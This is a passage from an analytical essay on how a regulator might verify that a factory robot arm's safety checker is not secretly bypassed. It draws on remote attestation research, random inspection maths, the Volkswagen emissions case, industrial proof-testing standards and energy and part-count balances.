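Both tests rely on readings that come from the right arm and reach the authority unchanged. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (Chen, Poskitt and Sun, 2021) discusses a similar reliance in behavioural attestation, which judges a controller by what it does instead of by its code. It describes an earlier proposal by Valente and colleagues, in which the verifier injects false control signals and checks the system's response against a model. Such monitoring can run on separate, inexpensive computers, but Chen and colleagues note that these must be trustworthy too.

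Their own monitor uses neural networks to predict a PLC's commands from its inputs. In the water treatment testbed, it detected all 120 of the code changes that had an effect. They argue that an attacker would find it extremely hard to alter the code while consistently fooling the networks. However, the monitor compares the PLC's inputs with its commands, so if someone connected another controller directly to a pump, the PLC's commands could still match the predictions.

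The authority could give its motion sensor a signing key and a tamper-resistant case, and attest the sensor's code. This would stop the operator from altering the readings after the sensor had taken them. The operator could still interfere with the signals that enter the sensor, as with the magnet placed next to a lorry's tachograph sensor.

PyCRA (2015) detects false signals sent to active sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back. It switches the sensor's emission off at random moments. A genuine response disappears at once, so anything the sensor still receives must come from another source. A conventional cryptographic challenge doesn't work for these sensors, because the object being sensed has no key and an attacker can receive the emitted signal too. Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on magnetic sensors of the kind that measure the speed of gears and wheels, and on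 radio-frequency identification tags.

Other researchers later found a way around PyCRA. An attacker whose electronics sample faster than the sensor's can notice the silence and stop transmitting before the sensor takes its next reading. Even without this weakness, the method would show only that the response came from a real object, which could be a second arm in another room.

The sensor therefore raises the same question that the authority started with, because its signature doesn't show where it is. The authority has to assume that the sensor is watching the arm that the operator says it is watching:

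Presented(*s*, arm) → Watches(*s*, arm).

This relies on the same faulty assumption as before, but about a sensor *s* instead of the checker. We now have to trust the sensor's position instead of the control path, and that position needs its own proof.

The move may still be worthwhile, because people can verify a sensor's view more easily than the absence of a hidden cable. A wide camera image can include the arm, its serial plate, the parts it produces and the people who work beside it, and a staged scene would have to reproduce all of these convincingly. The authority could also seal a motion sensor to the arm's hand and compare its readings with the camera's. To pass this comparison, the operator would have to move the sealed sensor to the second arm or imitate its movements exactly. An honest factory may object to a permanent camera that shows outsiders how it makes its products.

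An inspector can avoid most of the placement problem by bringing their own sensor. With a camera on a tripod, the inspector can see which arm is in view, and the camera can send its readings to the authority over its own connection. If the camera is accurate to 1 millimetre and takes 100 pictures a second, the correlation needs 55 seconds, and the whole-motion test can use the same pictures. The result applies only to those 55 seconds, so an operator who expected the visit could have reconnected the checker that morning.

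## How long does a passed check stay true?

The inspector's 55-second test gives no information about the rest of the day, so it can't rule out arrangement 5, in which the operator uses the bypass only between checks.

### Malware that deletes itself

Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, counts TOCTOU attacks among the most common attacks on attestation and gives nonces as the usual countermeasure. But a nonce only rules out old answers, so malware can still do its damage and delete itself before the next check, which the device then passes.

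*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's electricity use. Malware could report false readings for a whole billing period and restore the original program just before the scheduled attestation. Keeping the schedule secret wouldn't help, because the malware can delete itself when it detects the request.

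Security against temporary changes to a device's program can be defined as a game. The verifier picks a starting time *t*₀ and sends its challenge at a later time *t*_att. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the answer even though the program differed from the expected one at any moment between *t*₀ and *t*_att. The attacker can win against ordinary attestation because it measures the program only at the end of that period.

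A device could measure itself repeatedly and save the results, but this would take up most of its time. Measuring 4 kilobytes takes about half a second on a typical 8-megahertz chip. If malware needs a million processor cycles (an eighth of a second) to enter and leave, the gap between measurements can never be longer than that, which leaves the chip less than 22% of its time for its real job. Malware that only has to switch an output on, such as to start a motor, would probably need far fewer cycles.

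De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon instead add a small circuit, called RATA, that records when the program last changed. No software can write to this record, and the attestation covers it. The verifier checks that the last change came before *t*₀. A version for chips without a clock stores the first authenticated challenge that arrives after a change, and the verifier looks up when it sent that challenge. Malware can't delete itself unnoticed, because RATA records the deletion as a change too.

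RATA doesn't detect arrangement 5, because the checker's program doesn't change when the operator switches a cable. A record of disconnected cables would be closer to what the authority needs, but a dummy load or a parallel cable would defeat that too.

### How often would the authority have to check?

The authority can also try to catch the bypass while it is open. Attestation alone cannot detect an open bypass, so "check" here means a test that can, such as a test of the arm's motion.

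The timing has to be unpredictable. If the authority makes one check at a random moment in each clock hour and it comes at ten past, the operator knows that the next 50 minutes are free. This doesn't happen if checks arrive independently at a constant average rate *r*, because a check that has just finished says nothing about when the next will come. A bypass that stays open for a time *T* then escapes with probability

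exp(−*rT*).

If checks come at random times, averaging one an hour, the chance that a ten-minute bypass falls between checks is exp(−1/6), or 85%. To catch 99% of such bypasses, *rT* (the average rate of checks times the length of the bypass) has to be 4.6, so checks must come every 2.2 minutes on average.

| Bypass open for | Chance of escape at one check an hour | Average gap between checks to catch 99% |
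|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 99.9% | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 85% | 2.2 minutes |
| 1 hour | 37% | 13 minutes |
| 8 hours | 0.03% | 1.7 hours |

Random checks work reasonably well against habitual cheating, because the chance of detection depends on the total time the bypass is open. An operator who opens it for ten minutes every day has a less than 1% chance of going undetected for 28 days at one check an hour. Random checks are almost useless against a single dangerous swing that takes two seconds. If each check is a 55-second motion test, running one every 2.2 minutes would cover about 40% of the arm's working time, so the authority might as well monitor it continuously.

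### Switching back before the answer is due

The formula assumes that the operator can't react to a check once it has begun. But the authority's challenge travels through the factory's network, which the operator controls. Let *s* be the time the operator needs to switch the checker back into the path, *h* the time an honest arm needs to answer, and *D* the deadline. The operator passes whenever

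*s* + *h* ≤ *D*.

The rate *r* doesn't appear, so an operator who can switch back in time passes every check, whatever the schedule. Encrypting the challenge doesn't solve this, because the operator can still tell that it has arrived. The network equipment can hold the message until the switch is complete and then deliver it.

These are rough figures for how long switching takes:

| Method | Typical time |
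|---|---|
| Moving a cable by hand | About a minute |
| Contactor (a heavy relay for motor power) | 20–50 milliseconds |
| Small relay for data signals | 5–10 milliseconds |
| Transistor switch | Microseconds or less |

A one-second deadline would catch an operator who has to move a cable, but not one who uses an electrical relay. The security chip that Fink and colleagues timed took three quarters of a second for each exchange, long enough for a contactor to switch many times. The authority could catch a transistor switch only by detecting a delay of microseconds, which is not feasible over the internet.

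However, the arm may take longer to return than the switch does. Suppose the bypass has moved the hand half a metre from where the approved commands would have put it. With a top speed of 2 metres a second and an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the hand needs 0.45 seconds to get back. A trusted sensor that records the arm's position at unannounced moments could catch it in the wrong place, because the operator would have no warning to move it back.

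The authority could also hide its challenges in a constant stream of encrypted messages of the same size, most of them meaningless. Or the checker could start its own tests on a secret schedule, so that no challenge has to arrive. The operator would then have to watch the checker's output for signs that a test has started, and would find none if the checker varies its commands all the time, as a continuous physical challenge requires.

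An operator who can't switch back in time might not answer and blame the network. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* finds that some protocols treat a device as compromised if its answer is late, while others list it separately as unresponsive. Treating every late answer as a failure would punish honest factories for network faults. But if the authority excuses 1% of an eight-hour shift as downtime, the operator can use the bypass for almost five minutes per shift.

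### Commands the checker should refuse

In a refusal test, the authority has a forbidden command sent to the arm, and the arm must stay still. If it moves, either the checker is faulty or the command bypassed it.

If the arm stays still after a forbidden command, the authority learns only about the route that command took. If a second cable bypassed the checker and ran to the drive's service port, the checker would still block a forbidden command sent to it, and the arm would pass without the second cable being tested. The operator's own planner therefore has to issue the command as it would in ordinary work, so that the command can take a bypass if there is one.

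The test must also be safe if the arm fails it, which rules out a full-speed swing past a real worker. The authority could have the checker act as if a worker were present when the area is empty, but the operator would see on camera that it was a test. The authority could also have the checker refuse harmless movements, such as any that end in a small region chosen in secret. But the operator knows the published safety rule, so it can recognize any refusal the rule doesn't explain as a test, obey it, and override the other refusals.

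If the operator couldn't tell tests from ordinary work, the only sure way to pass would be to obey every refusal, which is all the authority wants. But a test is usually safer than the real situation, and whatever makes it safer may also let the operator recognize it.

### Volkswagen's software recognised the test

The best-documented case of a device recognising a test is Volkswagen's diesel emissions software. IAV, an engineering company half owned by Volkswagen, described it in a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using published sequences of speeds, and engineers at the two companies designed software to recognise these sequences. The car met the limit for nitrogen oxides during a test, but on the road the software made the emissions controls much less effective, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

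Volkswagen admitted in its agreement with the Department of Justice that supervisors knew about the software and hid it from regulators. About 590,000 cars had such software, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The manufacturer controlled the software that ran the emissions equipment, so it didn't have to disconnect anything. The case is therefore evidence about recognising tests, not about bypassing a separate checker. But the arm's operator could use the same method by running a program that looks for the authority's usual test commands and turns off the bypass when it finds them.

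Software can also mistake ordinary use for a test. The Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* of six Volkswagen employees alleges that parts of some cars began to fail around 2012, and that Volkswagen's engineers suspected the software was staying in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take for long. If the authority's tests look like ordinary work, the arm's operator will similarly either lose production to false alarms or risk missing a real test.

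Measurements outside the official test exposed the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation.

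In a letter titled *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), the EPA told car manufacturers to expect additional tests under conditions that drivers might reasonably meet in normal use. The agency didn't specify which driving cycles it would use, so manufacturers couldn't program a car to recognise them in advance. It also warned that certification might take longer.

### Proof tests in industry

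Chemical plants have long relied on safety systems that may sit idle for years, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in the process industries. IEC 61511 requires proof tests. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) quotes the standard's definition of a proof test as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures".

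Suppose such failures occur at random at a rate λ, and a test every *T*_p hours finds them all. A failure then goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the chance that the system won't work when needed is about

λ*T*_p/2.

In Green and Bell's example, the failure rate λ is 1.6 failures per million hours. Testing the system every year gives an average failure probability of 0.7%. Testing it every two years doubles that to 1.4%, which puts the system in a lower class of reliability.

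Real tests miss some failures. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that some parts can't be tested without destroying them, and others can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running. The missed failures accumulate. For a component with a lower failure rate, Green and Bell calculate that the average failure probability over ten years nearly doubles if annual tests find 90% of failures instead of all of them.

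The calculation doesn't apply to an operator who hides a bypass. A worn valve is still worn when somebody tests it, but an operator can close the bypass before the test and reopen it afterwards. If the bypass is open for ten minutes in every eight-hour shift, the checker is bypassed about 2% of the time. Testing more often doesn't reduce this if the operator always knows when a test is coming.

Industry is more familiar with bypasses that staff open for a good reason, such as repairing a sensor without shutting down the plant. Instrumentation Tools, a trade site, advises plants to track each bypass and make sure the protection returns to service. Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* adds time limits, so that a bypass opened for a repair doesn't become permanent. Green and Bell also recommend that reviewers of a failed test ask whether somebody had disabled the function,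 for instance by disconnecting wires.

These procedures assume that the operator wants the plant's safety system to work. A dishonest operator won't record a bypass. Still, a rule requiring every bypass to be recorded would help the authority, which could treat an unrecorded bypass as an offence without having to prove why the operator opened it.

Even when a plant is run honestly, proof tests are only part of what IEC 61511 calls for. ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* calls it folly to rely on them alone. It reports that many companies once considered regular proof tests sufficient because the standard's original clauses on operation and maintenance set out aims without specific requirements.

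### Adding up the work

The authority could instead compare the work that the checker approved with an independent total of what the arm did. An electricity meter keeps counting while the bypass is open, and closing the bypass before an inspection doesn't turn the meter back. The meter gives the authority a history of the arm's use, as RATA's record does for a program. It is also an independent check on the arm, like the tachograph's second motion source in a lorry, but over a longer period.

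Let *A* be the total that the approved commands should have used, *B* the amount used through the bypass, and *e* the error in the measurement and the prediction. The meter then shows

*M* = *A* + *B* + *e*.

The authority knows *M* and *A*, so it can detect *B* only if *B* is larger than the error it has to allow for. Suppose the arm works an eight-hour shift and makes one part every 30 seconds at the fastest speed the safety rule allows. With illustrative errors, the balance looks like this:

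| Total | Approved in one shift | Error | Largest unseen bypass | Equivalent working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4 kilowatt-hours | 1% | 40 watt-hours | 4.8 minutes |
| Travel of the hand | 10 kilometres | 0.1% | 10 metres | 29 seconds |
| Parts made | 960 | 2 parts | 2 parts | 1 minute |

The last column assumes that the bypassed work is added to the approved work and uses energy, distance and parts at the normal rate. Energy measurements are much worse at detecting excessive speed than extra work. If the moving part of the arm has a mass of 20 kilograms, its kinetic energy is 10 joules at 1 metre a second and 40 joules at 2 metres a second. If the drive turns the braking energy into heat, a fast swing uses about 30 joules more than a slow one. The 40 watt-hours of error are 144,000 joules, enough to hide 4,800 fast swings in a single shift.

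The operator can also try to make the approved energy and travel match the real arm's totals. While the real arm works fast through the bypass, the operator sends the checker the same job at a permitted speed, with a dummy load on its output. The approved totals then rise too, even though the checker isn't moving the real arm.

The number of parts is harder to cover up. In ten minutes, the checker can approve movements for at most 20 parts. If the bypass cuts the time for each part to 20 seconds, the arm makes 30, and the difference of ten is well above the counting error. An operator who opened the bypass to increase production can't profit from it without making the extra parts that reveal it. The operator might run the checker with its dummy load overnight to build up spare approvals, so the authority should compare the totals every hour.

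A similar comparison might have exposed some of Volkswagen's cars. The Department of Justice alleged that certain larger engines injected less urea solution into the exhaust on the road than during tests, partly to allow a smaller tank. If so, owners would have bought too little solution to clean the exhaust over the distance they drove.

The meter's placement matters as much as its accuracy. A meter on the drive's power cable misses a second drive plugged into another socket. The factory's main meter counts both, but if the factory uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours in a shift, a 1% error is 40 kilowatt-hours, ten times what the arm uses. A sealed counter in each joint may be the best option, because it records movement whichever drive causes it. It should add up movement in both directions so that the operator can't wind it back. As with any other sensor, the authority still has to trust that the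 counter is in the right arm.

Hourly totals also reveal less about the factory than a permanent camera, so honest operators may accept them more readily. But a dishonest operator who knows the margin can use all of it every day. The 4.8 minutes per shift that the energy meter can miss add up to 20 hours over a year of 250 shifts. Even the 10 metres that the travel counter can miss are enough for 20 half-metre swings per shift, any one of which could hit a worker.
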